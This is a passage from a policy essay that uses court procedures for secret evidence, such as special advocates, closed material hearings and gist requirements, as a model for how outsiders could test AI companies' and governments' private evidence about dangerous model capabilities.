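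Another reason for caution is that military judges had usually reviewed the detentions first and may have removed some of the weakest cases. The count also leaves out any case in which the state noticed a judge's doubts and quietly agreed to let someone go. Still, if a reader has never disagreed, outsiders can't tell whether the approvals were careful or automatic.

### When MI5 misled the courts

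Neither study could show how often officials mislead judges, because studies can only include falsehoods that someone has discovered. One came to light in a recent British case. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying an MI5 informant, known as X, whom the BBC described as a violent neo-Nazi who had abused his girlfriend. The court let the BBC broadcast the story without naming him. An MI5 officer had falsely told the judges that the agency had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are.

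That was false, because in 2020 an MI5 official had told the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone that X was an informant, while trying to talk him out of a story. MI5 gave the same false account to two other courts during a claim by X's former girlfriend, and relied on the policy to keep much of that case secret from her. MI5 corrected the account and apologised only after the BBC challenged it with evidence of the conversations.

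Two official investigations blamed the false evidence on mistakes rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead. In July 2025 three High Court judges, including the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, ruled that both investigations were seriously flawed and that the court could not rely on their conclusions. They called for a new, independent investigation and did not rule out contempt proceedings. The new investigation went to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies.

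This one case shows how someone can catch a false statement made under a duty of candour, though not how often MI5 misleads judges. The judges could not have discovered the false statement themselves. The BBC could because its reporter had taken part in the conversations and learned what MI5 was telling the court about them. No outsider could have contradicted a false statement about something that happened entirely inside MI5. Much of an AI company's private testing happens entirely inside the company, so a false account of it would probably come to light only if an employee or contractor spoke up.

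### Why the TikTok judges set the secret evidence aside

American judges chose not to rely on evidence that only they and the government could see when they ruled on a TikTok case. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. When TikTok challenged the law, the Justice Department filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. A federal appeals court found the public evidence sufficient and upheld the law on that basis in December 2024. The Supreme Court did the same in January 2025, and wrote that its analysis made no reference to the classified filings.

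Neither court ruled that secret evidence is always improper. In a separate opinion, though, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the decision to leave the classified material aside. He wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns", because people should normally have the chance to show that the evidence against them is untrue.

The government could argue most of its case in public because its threat model contained little hazardous information. It said Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or change what Americans see, and TikTok could respond to each step of that argument. But the judges did not test the argument as hard as a skeptic might. The government acknowledged it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and the appeals court deferred to the government's judgement about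 what China might do. A skeptic of an AI threat model has no duty to defer.

### A government office as the only reader

With AI, the only one to see the withheld evidence is more likely to be a government office than a judge. The main such office in the United States was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department that tested companies' models before release and published some of its findings. In June 2026 White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

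The pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order. It came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, moves the central judgement to an intelligence agency. Several departments must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The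 government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require it to publish anything.

Some of the objections came from the president's own party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public report on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported the NSA's involvement, so he was asking for both kinds of testing.

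The centre did still release some findings in July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent body. The centre wrote the assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has its own access to companies' models. One test measured whether a model that is told about a software flaw can build a working attack on it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the Chinese model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the assessment did not name.

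This publication weakens the case for withholding everything. The two governments disclosed how well AI models can hack, including an average for the strongest American ones, and evidently thought this was safe. The scores give an attacker no usable method. A skeptic may also notice that the report exempted from the pause made a Chinese competitor look weak. Milgrom's salesman would make the same choice, although a government might also worry less about exposing a foreign model.

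By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

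On November 24 the government asked for public comments by February 22 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers the comparison that GAO's chatbot tests lacked. Outsiders can now criticise the proposed methods, but they still need the results to judge any particular model.

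### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The rules for the voluntary reviews are secret too. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish them and would show them only to selected companies. A commentator at Semafor compared this to approving medicines by secret methods, but suspected the government did not yet have much to hide. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework, but conceded there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

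Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. Allen (2026) explained for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that it wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections for a related programme, and new models were already going through review.

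The government's first response was 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

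The refusal came on October 30, a month after the date in the complaint. The government said that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter, which describes each record without revealing its contents:

| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
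| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

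The government said that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That reason covers the framework and the messages, but not the draft order, which is the only record it identified as dealing with its legal authority. For the messages, the government also explained that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. So even within 60 pages, it gave several reasons for secrecy, and only some concern danger to the public.

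As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds. The law allows a judge to read the records privately, so this dispute could also end with a judge as the only outside reader. The judge could usefully check whether the government has classified seven pages without good reason, or could release some of them. But the judge would be deciding only whether the government may keep the framework secret, and could rule for the government even if its testing programme is bad at finding dangerous models.

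### What an official reader adds

The NSA is in some ways much better able than a judge to assess the evidence. It can run its own tests on a model instead of relying on the company's account, and it employs people who find weaknesses in software. Its mistakes should therefore be fairly independent of the company's. A published NSA finding that contradicted a company's warning would deserve serious attention, at least on hacking.

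Under the current arrangement, a skeptic may never hear whether the agency found a danger. If the agency stays silent either way, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. The skeptic learns little more from news that the government has examined a model, because the government might routinely examine every leading model. Officials could still use what they learned to make better decisions, and that may be the programme's main benefit, but it does not give outsiders a reason to believe a particular threat model.

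The order also limits what the agency can examine. Participation is voluntary, and the order refers to access to models, not to a company's internal records. The agency could therefore test whether a model can break into a computer system without ever seeing the private experiment behind the company's warning. The order's benchmarking process covers only hacking, so it would not settle a claim about biological weapons.

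The government could give skeptics much more information without publishing anything that would help an attacker. It could announce whether each model crossed the NSA's threshold, how it scored, and whether the testers disagreed with the developer. The Kimi K3 assessment already did part of this. These announcements would be most useful if the government committed to them before it knew the results, because then it couldn't publish only the convenient ones.

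## Special advocates: lawyers who see what their client cannot

When a judge or an agency reads a claimant's file alone, nobody argues the other side. Britain addresses this with special advocates, lawyers who act for the person excluded from the hearing. They question the government's witnesses and press it to release more of the withheld evidence. Once advocates have read that evidence, they may no longer talk freely with the person they act for.

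### How Britain came to use them

In the early 1990s the British government wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a security risk. Three advisers reviewed the secret case against him. He could not bring a lawyer, he learned only an outline of the allegations, and ministers could ignore the advisers' recommendation. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this fell short of a proper review. It noted that Canada protected its secrets while letting a security-cleared lawyer question witnesses on behalf of the person excluded from the hearing. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears deportation appeals involving national security, and gave it special advocates.

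From 2001 ministers could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Some people refused to deal with their special advocates because the law officers who appointed the advocates were also those ministers' chief legal advisers, according to the High Court judgment in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026). In 2005 a committee of MPs proposed that excluded people should nominate an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. The government agreed, and nearly all excluded people have chosen their own advocate since.

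Closed hearings spread to ordinary lawsuits after *Al Rawi* (2011). Former Guantánamo detainees were suing British intelligence agencies over their treatment, and the government wanted to defend itself with evidence the detainees could not see. The Supreme Court held that only Parliament could allow this in a claim for damages, and ministers then asked Parliament to do so. They argued that public interest immunity forced the government to settle claims it might have won, because neither side could use evidence excluded under it.

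The special advocates opposed the plan. According to openDemocracy's *Slow creep of complacency and soul of English justice*, they called it "insupportable", and the justice secretary, Kenneth Clarke, admitted that their submission had caused him the greatest concern. A parliamentary committee had already drawn on their experience of terrorism cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *Should more trials be held in secret?* (2011) quotes the committee's view that closed hearings could not deliver enough procedural justice even with special advocates. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012) reports that fifty advocates repeated in June 2012 that ministers had not made their case. Parliament still passed the Justice and Security Act in 2013, which allows closed hearings in civil cases in the higher courts, but only to protect national security.

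### How a case runs

Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States holds at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government under this system. He says his captors tortured him in secret CIA prisons in 2005 and 2006, and that British agencies sent questions for his interrogators when they knew or should have known about the torture. In May 2024 the government applied for a declaration, a judge's ruling that allows a party to ask to withhold material in the case. Al-Libi nominated two special advocates, Tim Buley and Rachel Toney, and the judge granted the declaration in June with both sides' consent.

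Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, describes the next steps in his review of the Act, the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). Until the government hands over the secret file, the advocate can talk freely with the excluded person and that person's ordinary lawyers. After that, the advocate needs permission for every message, and the government sees the draft and can object. The excluded person may still send the advocate anything, but without permission the advocate can only acknowledge receipt. When there are two advocates, the government can give the file to one first. The other can then keep talking to the excluded person, though the two advocates can't discuss the file.

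The advocate and the government then argue over disclosure. The advocate may say that the government has not searched widely enough for relevant documents. The advocate also lists passages that could safely go to the excluded side, in full or as a gist. The two sides agree on many of these, and the judge decides the rest. If the government loses, it can still refuse to release a passage, but the judge can then bar it from relying on the material or make it concede a point the material would have helped the other side prove. The government told Ouseley that it had never refused in this way.

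At the closed hearing, the advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses and call others. Afterwards the judge writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one with the reasons that have to stay secret. The intelligence agencies check the open draft for secrets, and the advocate can argue that it should include more of the reasoning.

### What Rachel Toney knew

Al-Libi's ordinary lawyers complained in July 2025 that the government's proposed search for documents was too narrow, but they had little to support this because they had seen none of the secret material. Toney had seen some of it. She had also been a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantánamo prisoner who had accused British agencies of complicity in his torture at CIA prisons. The government had already searched for documents in his case.

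Toney still had the secret files from the Zubaydah case and her notes on them. At closed hearings in November and December she used them to ask why the government wanted to search differently this time. Chamberlain, who was hearing the case, ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure. Nobody else on al-Libi's side could have made the comparison. She had caught an inadequate search rather than a false statement, but a search that misses documents can mislead a court just as badly.

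The intelligence agencies were unhappy that Toney had the files. A caseworker wrote in December that she "should not have access to that material". In January 2026 staff from the Government Legal Department, which represents the government in court, went into her office and took papers from her safe. Some were legally privileged, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*. The judge held in June that the court rules on disclosed documents also apply to special advocates. Those rules generally let a party use documents only in the case they were disclosed for, unless the court or the owner agrees. Another advocate may therefore need permission to do what Toney did.

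An advocate also cannot supply facts that only the client knows. The case in which MI5 gave false evidence about its informant X had been under the closed procedure since February 2022. Under the rules, the government cannot rely on secret material at a hearing unless the excluded side has a special advocate. The BBC still had to use its own knowledge to expose the falsehood.

### The record since 2013

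Ouseley counted 54 applications for declarations in the Act's first five years, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most of them. A judge may refuse a declaration even when a case meets the legal conditions, but none had done so, and none had later revoked one. The figures have not changed much since. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 applications, 16 declarations and no revocations in the year to June 2025.

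Ministers wanted the Act so they could fight claims for damages instead of settling them. In the period Ouseley studied, nearly all of those claims settled anyway and none went to trial. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the claims were strong. The process is also slow. One claim over wrongful arrest in Northern Ireland was dismissed in 2025, more than nine years after the police first applied for a declaration.

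Ouseley concluded that the Act was broadly working as Parliament intended and that most fears about it had not come true. He found no sign that ministers were citing national security to hide embarrassing conduct. His view deserves weight because he could read closed judgments, which most critics cannot. But he had chaired the Special Immigration Appeals Commission from 2003 to 2006, according to the government's page on the *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*, and his terms of reference did not let him ask whether closed hearings should exist. The ordinary lawyers who act for excluded people in England and Wales sent him no evidence, and he relied mainly on the special advocates for that side's view.

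### What the advocates complain about

Thirty-three special advocates wrote jointly to Ouseley that their power to call evidence was largely illusory. Between them they had worked on every case under the Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). In five years, special advocates had called expert witnesses in only one case. A lawyer can often manage without an expert in a dispute about who met whom, but probably not in one about whether an amateur could culture a virus.

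They also complained about the limits on contact. The government often blocked messages to the excluded side because they would reveal something about the strength of the secret case, and it blocked optimistic messages more readily. An excluded person who knew this could reasonably treat silence as mildly good news.

Late disclosure made the early conversations less useful. The advocates said government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and wait for someone to ask for the harmless parts. So in the only period when an advocate and the excluded person could talk freely, the advocate might have much less to ask about than was necessary. The government blamed delays on the advocates' requests for disclosure and contact, and Ouseley did not decide who was right.

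Ouseley agreed with the special advocates that they needed better resources. In 2012 the government had promised a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments to help advocates find earlier rulings, but it let the project lapse. The courts instead set up a library of the full judgments, kept on paper in a secure area. When Ouseley inspected it, no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it. Most of his 20 recommendations were small changes to procedure, but he put better support for special advocates first and called the need in Northern Ireland urgent.

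The government complained to Ouseley that excluded people's lawyers were asking for particular special advocates, and said this "should be discouraged", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021). He saw no reason to discourage it, but accepted that officials should check whether an advocate already knew secrets from an earlier case that they might accidentally reveal in conversation.

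By April 2024, the review had gone 17 months without an official response. That month, 25 special advocates told the attorney general that they could not in good conscience take new cases. They made up most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). Its author had made the same decision the previous October, after more than 20 years in the role. He noted that pay rates had not changed since 2001.

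The government replied in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024) on 29 May, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. It promised two databases, more training and a secure office in Belfast, and agreed to propose rules that would let advocates raise new legal grounds from the secret material. It rejected four recommendations, including one to let special advocates attend settlement talks. It said such talks rarely depend on the secret evidence and usually happen in places that aren't secure. The second reason is fair, but the first is hard to reconcile with Ouseley's observation that damages claims tended to settle after the secret argument over disclosure had finished but before the government released anything. At that point the advocate and the government know how strong the secret case is, while the claimant deciding whether to settle does not.

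The Law Gazette reported that the reply had done little to satisfy the advocates. But closed hearings continued. Buley and Toney took al-Libi's case within weeks of the refusal, and judges kept granting declarations.

### When a closed hearing helps the person outside

Some claimants would lose without a closed hearing. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, challenged the government's decision to keep licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal in 2019. Courts normally presume that officials followed a proper process unless someone shows otherwise. Ouseley says the evidence against that presumption was in the closed material. Under public interest immunity, the judges would almost certainly have excluded that material, and the group would probably have lost. The group's own barrister, Martin Chamberlain, who later became the judge in al-Libi's case, took the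 same view.

Critics have proposed improving immunity instead. *Secret Evidence*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, recommended advocates who would argue for disclosure when the government claims immunity. That might get more documents released, but would not have helped the arms trade campaigners if the documents in their case really were too sensitive to release.

A claimant's secret file can contain the best evidence against the claimant, and a skeptic who refuses on principle to let anyone rely on private evidence gives up the chance to find it. This does not show that closed hearings help excluded people on balance. Ouseley thought they had helped the excluded person in some cases and, in others, let the government win where it could not otherwise have defended the case.

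### Before and after in Canada

Canada comes closest to a before-and-after test of special advocates. Its government can try to deport a non-citizen as a security risk by issuing a security certificate, which a federal judge then reviews. Until 2008 the judge read the secret evidence with no one there to argue for the person named. In *Charkaoui* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional and gave Parliament a year to fix it. Parliament adopted special advocates in early 2008, and the government issued new certificates against five men.

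| Man | Earlier certificate, judge alone | New certificate, with special advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adil Charkaoui | No ruling on whether it was reasonable | Collapsed in 2009, after ministers withdrew evidence to avoid disclosing it |
| Hassan Almrei | Upheld in 2001 | Quashed in 2009 |
| Mohamed Harkat | Upheld in 2005 | Upheld in 2010, and by the Supreme Court in 2014 |
| Mahmoud Jaballah | Upheld in 2006 | Quashed in 2016 |
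| Mohamed Mahjoub | Upheld in 2001 | Upheld in 2013 |

Three of the five new certificates failed. Judges sitting alone had upheld earlier certificates against four of the men, but when special advocates took part, judges upheld new certificates against only two of those four. In Almrei's case, the judge also found that ministers and the intelligence service had breached their duty of candour.

Five cases can't prove much, and the advocates were not the only change. In 2008 the Supreme Court also told the intelligence service to keep its original notes and give them to the judge, so later judges had more to read. Some of the evidence was also older by then. And even without special advocates, a judge had thrown out a still earlier certificate against Jaballah in 1999. Still, this is better evidence than anything from Britain, because many of the allegations stayed the same while the procedure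 changed. It suggests that judges who hear only one side approve some cases that would fail if someone argued against them.

### An advocate for the skeptics

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which says it has private evidence that its model could help someone start a pandemic, wants a law based on that evidence. Skeptics could choose an advocate to read the evidence and argue against it before a neutral panel. The panel would publish as much of its conclusions and reasons as it safely could and keep the rest secret.

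Choosing the advocate is harder than in court because a public argument may have thousands of skeptics who disagree with one another, rather than one excluded person. One solution is to let people who have already published specific objections to such claims nominate candidates and agree on one. The company should not choose the advocate or pay the fee directly, since excluded people may boycott an advocate their opponent picked, as happened early on in Britain.

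The advocate also needs a technical expert with access to the same file from the first day. A lawyer can spot a contradiction between two test reports, but is unlikely to notice that a laboratory step would fail. Letting another person read the file adds risk, but only a little if that person already works with dangerous pathogens.

Some material in the file will be more dangerous than the rest, so the panel could hold hearings at more than one level of secrecy. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe a British tribunal that did this when Apple and several campaign groups challenged the home secretary's power to give technology companies secret surveillance orders. Everyone attended the public session. The campaign groups were excluded from a second session, and both they and Apple were excluded from a third. The tribunal's own lawyer argued for whoever was excluded. An AI panel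 could let some skeptics see material that is only commercially sensitive, and keep the dangerous steps for a session with the advocate and the expert.

Skeptics would probably want a special advocate even if a panel of competent investigators reviewed the evidence, particularly if its members came from the small group of people who already work on AI risk. Some people will object that such a panel doesn't need an opponent, and the chair of the public inquiry into the 1998 Omagh bombing took roughly that position. Most of the survivors and families taking part had asked for special advocates at its closed hearings, according to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the applications for the appointment of special advocates*, but in November 2025 the chair decided that they were neither necessary nor desirable. Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* reported that a judge later left special advocates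 out as well. An inquiry has its own lawyers to question witnesses, so it is less one-sided than a judge who hears only from the government, but the families still wanted somebody there to represent them.

### Questions to collect before the file is opened

The advocate can't tell the skeptics what is in the file, so most of their useful conversation has to happen before the advocate reads it. The skeptics won't know what kind of evidence to challenge, but they can prepare questions for each kind the file might contain.

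| If the file relies on | The advocate should ask |
| --- | --- |
| A trial in which people used the model | What did a similar group manage with ordinary internet access? Did the company define success before it saw the results? |
| Experts' ratings of the model's answers | Did the experts know which answers came from the model? Did anybody try a harmless version of the instructions? |
| A plan that the model wrote | Which steps already appear in the public sources on the skeptics' list? Which steps need practical skill that text can't teach? |
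| A score on a test of knowledge | How do working specialists score? What connects a high score to success in a laboratory? |
| A version of the model without safeguards | How often does the released version give the same help, and after how many attempts? |

Collecting these questions early also keeps them from revealing what is in the file, a problem special advocates face when they send questions after reading it. Asking about a particular laboratory technique at that point, for example, reveals something about the evidence. A list avoids this if it covers every likely kind of evidence and is written before the advocate has read anything.

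The skeptics should also write down what would change their minds. For example, they might accept the claim if novices with the model finished a certain task at least twice as often as novices without it, in a trial with at least 50 people in each group. The panel could then announce which conditions the evidence met, usually without describing the experiment. This would commit the skeptics as well as the company, because the skeptics would find it awkward to ask for a larger trial once their own conditions were met.

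They should list the public papers they consider relevant, so the expert can check whether a supposedly new danger is already known. They can also keep writing after the expert has opened the file. Al-Libi can still send letters that his advocates may read but not answer, and an advocate for AI skeptics could likewise follow the whole public debate without replying.

### What is missing outside a court

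The company from the example might take part voluntarily, but a voluntary panel would lack three things that special advocates rely on: a judge who can give orders, the power to compel documents, and a duty of candour enforced by penalties.

The judge's power is the easiest to replace. When the company and the advocate disagree about whether a passage is too dangerous to publish, the panel can copy the British rule and let the company choose between releasing the passage and no longer relying on it. The panel then doesn't need to force publication. If the company refuses both options, the panel can say so publicly and leave that evidence out of its conclusion. Given what happened to Toney's notes, the panel should also keep the advocate's notes itself.

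Documents are a bigger problem, because an advocate can only attack what is in the file. In the earlier example, the company's warning brought the skeptic's estimate to 9.5%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a panel hearing only from the company would endorse a real danger with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6, and that an advocate makes the panel harder to convince, lowering these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.25. The panel's endorsement would then raise the skeptic's estimate to about 25% with an advocate, compared with 14% without one.

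Now suppose that the company leaves the most damaging results out of the file in half of the cases where the danger is not real. The advocate can't help in those cases, so the panel endorses the claim 60% of the time, as it would without one. The panel's overall chance of endorsing a false danger rises to 42.5%, and its endorsement raises the skeptic's estimate that the danger is real to only about 17%. On these numbers, the missing documents remove most of the benefit the skeptic got from the advocate.

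A contract could recover some of that. Before the advocate reads anything, the company could agree to list every relevant experiment, including abandoned ones, and let an outside technician check the list against its computing records. Experience would also help, because an advocate who had worked on three companies' files would know which tests they normally run and could ask why one was absent, much as Toney did. Companies will dislike this for the same reason the intelligence agencies did, and they will also worry that the advocate may carry trade secrets to a competitor.

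A duty of candour is the hardest part to imitate. A named executive could sign a statement that the file includes everything the company knows that weakens its claim. Investors or regulators might have grounds to act if the statement proved false, but a lawyer who misleads a judge risks losing their career and possibly going to prison. Even those penalties did not keep false evidence out of the MI5 case, so the advocate should be able to interview the staff who ran the tests, without their managers present, instead of relying on the company's summary.

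A company could also withdraw when the hearing goes badly. In Britain, cases often settle before anyone outside learns how strong the secret evidence was. The panel should therefore announce each review when it begins and report if the company withdraws.

A company that can withdraw from the panel may never agree to it. Legislators could give it a reason to agree by borrowing the English court rule on secret material and giving no weight to a private threat model until a special advocate has had the chance to challenge it. That would put some pressure on a company that wants a law passed, but none on a company that plays down the risks of its own model, because that company isn't asking legislators for anything.

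## Summaries: how much the excluded side must be told

With a gist of the withheld evidence, skeptics would know what kind of evidence their advocate will face and would not have to prepare questions for every kind. Courts have had to decide how much a government must tell the excluded side for a hearing to be fair.

### The minimum in terrorism cases

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights set a minimum for what the excluded side must be told. Eleven people whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists brought the case. The court accepted that a government may hide its sources and most of its evidence, but held that a special advocate cannot help "in any useful way" unless the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. If the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place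 between stated dates, he can offer an alibi or explain why he was there without learning who reported him. The hearing is unfair if the government makes only general assertions and wins mainly on secret evidence.

Less than four months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords applied this to control orders. These let the home secretary restrict terrorism suspects' movements, sometimes almost to the point of house arrest. One of the three men in the case, AF, had shown that his links with the people named in the open case were innocent, but this didn't help him because the real case against him was secret. The open case against another, AE, alleged that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree", which he could only deny in general terms.

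The government argued that judges could ask what difference a gist would have made, because a suspect loses nothing by not hearing secret evidence so strong that no answer could succeed. An appeal judge, Stephen Sedley, had already replied that it is "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought judges could usually recognise a hopeless defence, but he still rejected the government's argument. A control order required only reasonable suspicion, which can rest on facts that the suspect could explain innocently, and a judge will not always be able to tell whether such an explanation exists. He added that suspects and their families resent penalties that nobody will explain, and that the public should not have to take justice on trust.

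Lord Hoffmann agreed to the result with "very considerable regret" because he thought the European court was wrong but Britain had to follow it. In his view, evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is. He may be right, but this is hard to check because suspects who never learn the allegation cannot offer the rebuttal that would prove him wrong.

UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* notes that all nine Lords followed the European ruling. The home secretary therefore had to tell each man more or stop relying on the secret evidence, even if the order then failed. In AF's case, the home secretary revoked the order rather than disclose more. Governments may not always have to revoke an order, since Baroness Hale had observed in an earlier case that authorities who are pushed often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

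The rule makes sense because an advocate cannot supply facts that only the client knows. Advocates can still usually test whether evidence is reliable and suggest innocent explanations for it, as Ouseley wrote in a 2008 judgment that the Lords quoted.

A thin gist would hurt skeptics of an AI threat model somewhat less than it hurt AF. Their objections mostly come from biology, engineering or statistics, and an expert who reads the file with the advocate may know the same things. A thin gist would still hurt them, because one expert will not know everything that a few thousand critics know between them.

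### What the excluded person stands to lose

Courts have not applied the same minimum everywhere. Kashif Tariq was a British immigration officer whose brother and cousin were arrested in 2006 during an investigation into a plot to attack transatlantic flights. The police released his brother without charge, and nothing suggested that Tariq was involved. The Home Office still withdrew his security clearance, saying that people suspected of such plots might put pressure on him. He sued for racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself partly with secret evidence.

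In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist, or summary, of the withheld evidence, because his liberty was not at stake. Lord Mance explained that if claimants had such a right, the government might have to pay claims it could have defeated, or a court might decide that it could not try the case fairly, and then Tariq would lose. Lord Kerr dissented because he thought that using evidence to defeat a man's claim while hiding it from him breached his right to a fair trial.

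European Union law gave more protection to a man known as ZZ, although he was not in detention either. He was a French and Algerian national with a British wife and eight children, and he had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years. In 2006 Britain refused him re-entry on security grounds. The tribunal that dismissed his appeal admitted that he had learned little of the case against him and nothing on "the critical issues".

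In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that ZZ must "in any event" learn the essence of the grounds for excluding him. The government could still withhold the underlying evidence if releasing it would, for example, endanger someone's life or expose a method of investigation. But the government had to prove that disclosure would harm security, and judges could not presume that its reasons were good. According to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), the English Court of Appeal then held that confidentiality could not justify hiding the essence of the grounds.

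The Supreme Court of Canada went further in one respect. In *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014), it ruled against Mohamed Harkat, one of the five men whose security certificates the government reissued in 2008, but it required an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure. The person must know the essence of the evidence as well as of the allegations. If a minister cannot safely reveal that much, the minister must withdraw the evidence, which may end the case. The court also told judges to be "vigilant and skeptical" about claims of secrecy, since governments tend to exaggerate them.

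A company that asks for a new AI law based on secret evidence is trying to impose something on others, as the home secretary was with AF. Someone who doubts the case for the law is like Tariq in not facing detention, but Tariq was suing the government, which wanted to use its secret evidence to defend itself. The choice the Lords gave the home secretary, to disclose more or stop relying on the evidence, therefore seems fair to the company too. That choice is harder to defend if a company is warning people about an immediate danger, because ignoring a true warning could be very harmful.

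### Who writes the summary

The side that holds the secret evidence normally writes the first draft of the summary. At Britain's immigration tribunal for security cases, the home secretary drafts a version of the evidence for the excluded person where possible. The special advocate can argue for more disclosure, and the tribunal must approve any summary it orders.

Under its rules, however, the tribunal approves the summary to make sure it contains nothing secret. The rules don't separately require it to check that the summary is a fair account of the original, so that check depends on the advocate and on the judges' general duty to be fair.

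Under the US *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980), when a judge rules that a criminal defendant may use a classified document, the prosecution can instead propose a summary, or a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. The defence can oppose this at a hearing. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the document would.

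If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the defendant may not reveal the document. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, but can choose a milder penalty, such as dismissing only some of them, ruling against the government on the point in question or striking out a witness's testimony. The government can appeal before any penalty takes effect, or change its mind and release the document.

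The test works best when the defendant already knows the secret, as a former intelligence officer might, because the defence can then point out what the summary omits. Earlier in the case, when the prosecution hands over its documents, the judge may privately review the government's request to provide a summary. The defence may then receive a summary of something it has never seen, and the judge has to guess which details a defence lawyer would find useful.

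Tariq's case shows why someone should be there to object to cuts. When the employment tribunal gave its reasons for holding closed hearings, a minister had one paragraph shortened and another removed. Tariq received the full version about eight weeks later. Lord Mance wrote that the missing passages seemed unlikely to affect national security, and guessed that the special advocate had got them released.

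### How a summary can mislead

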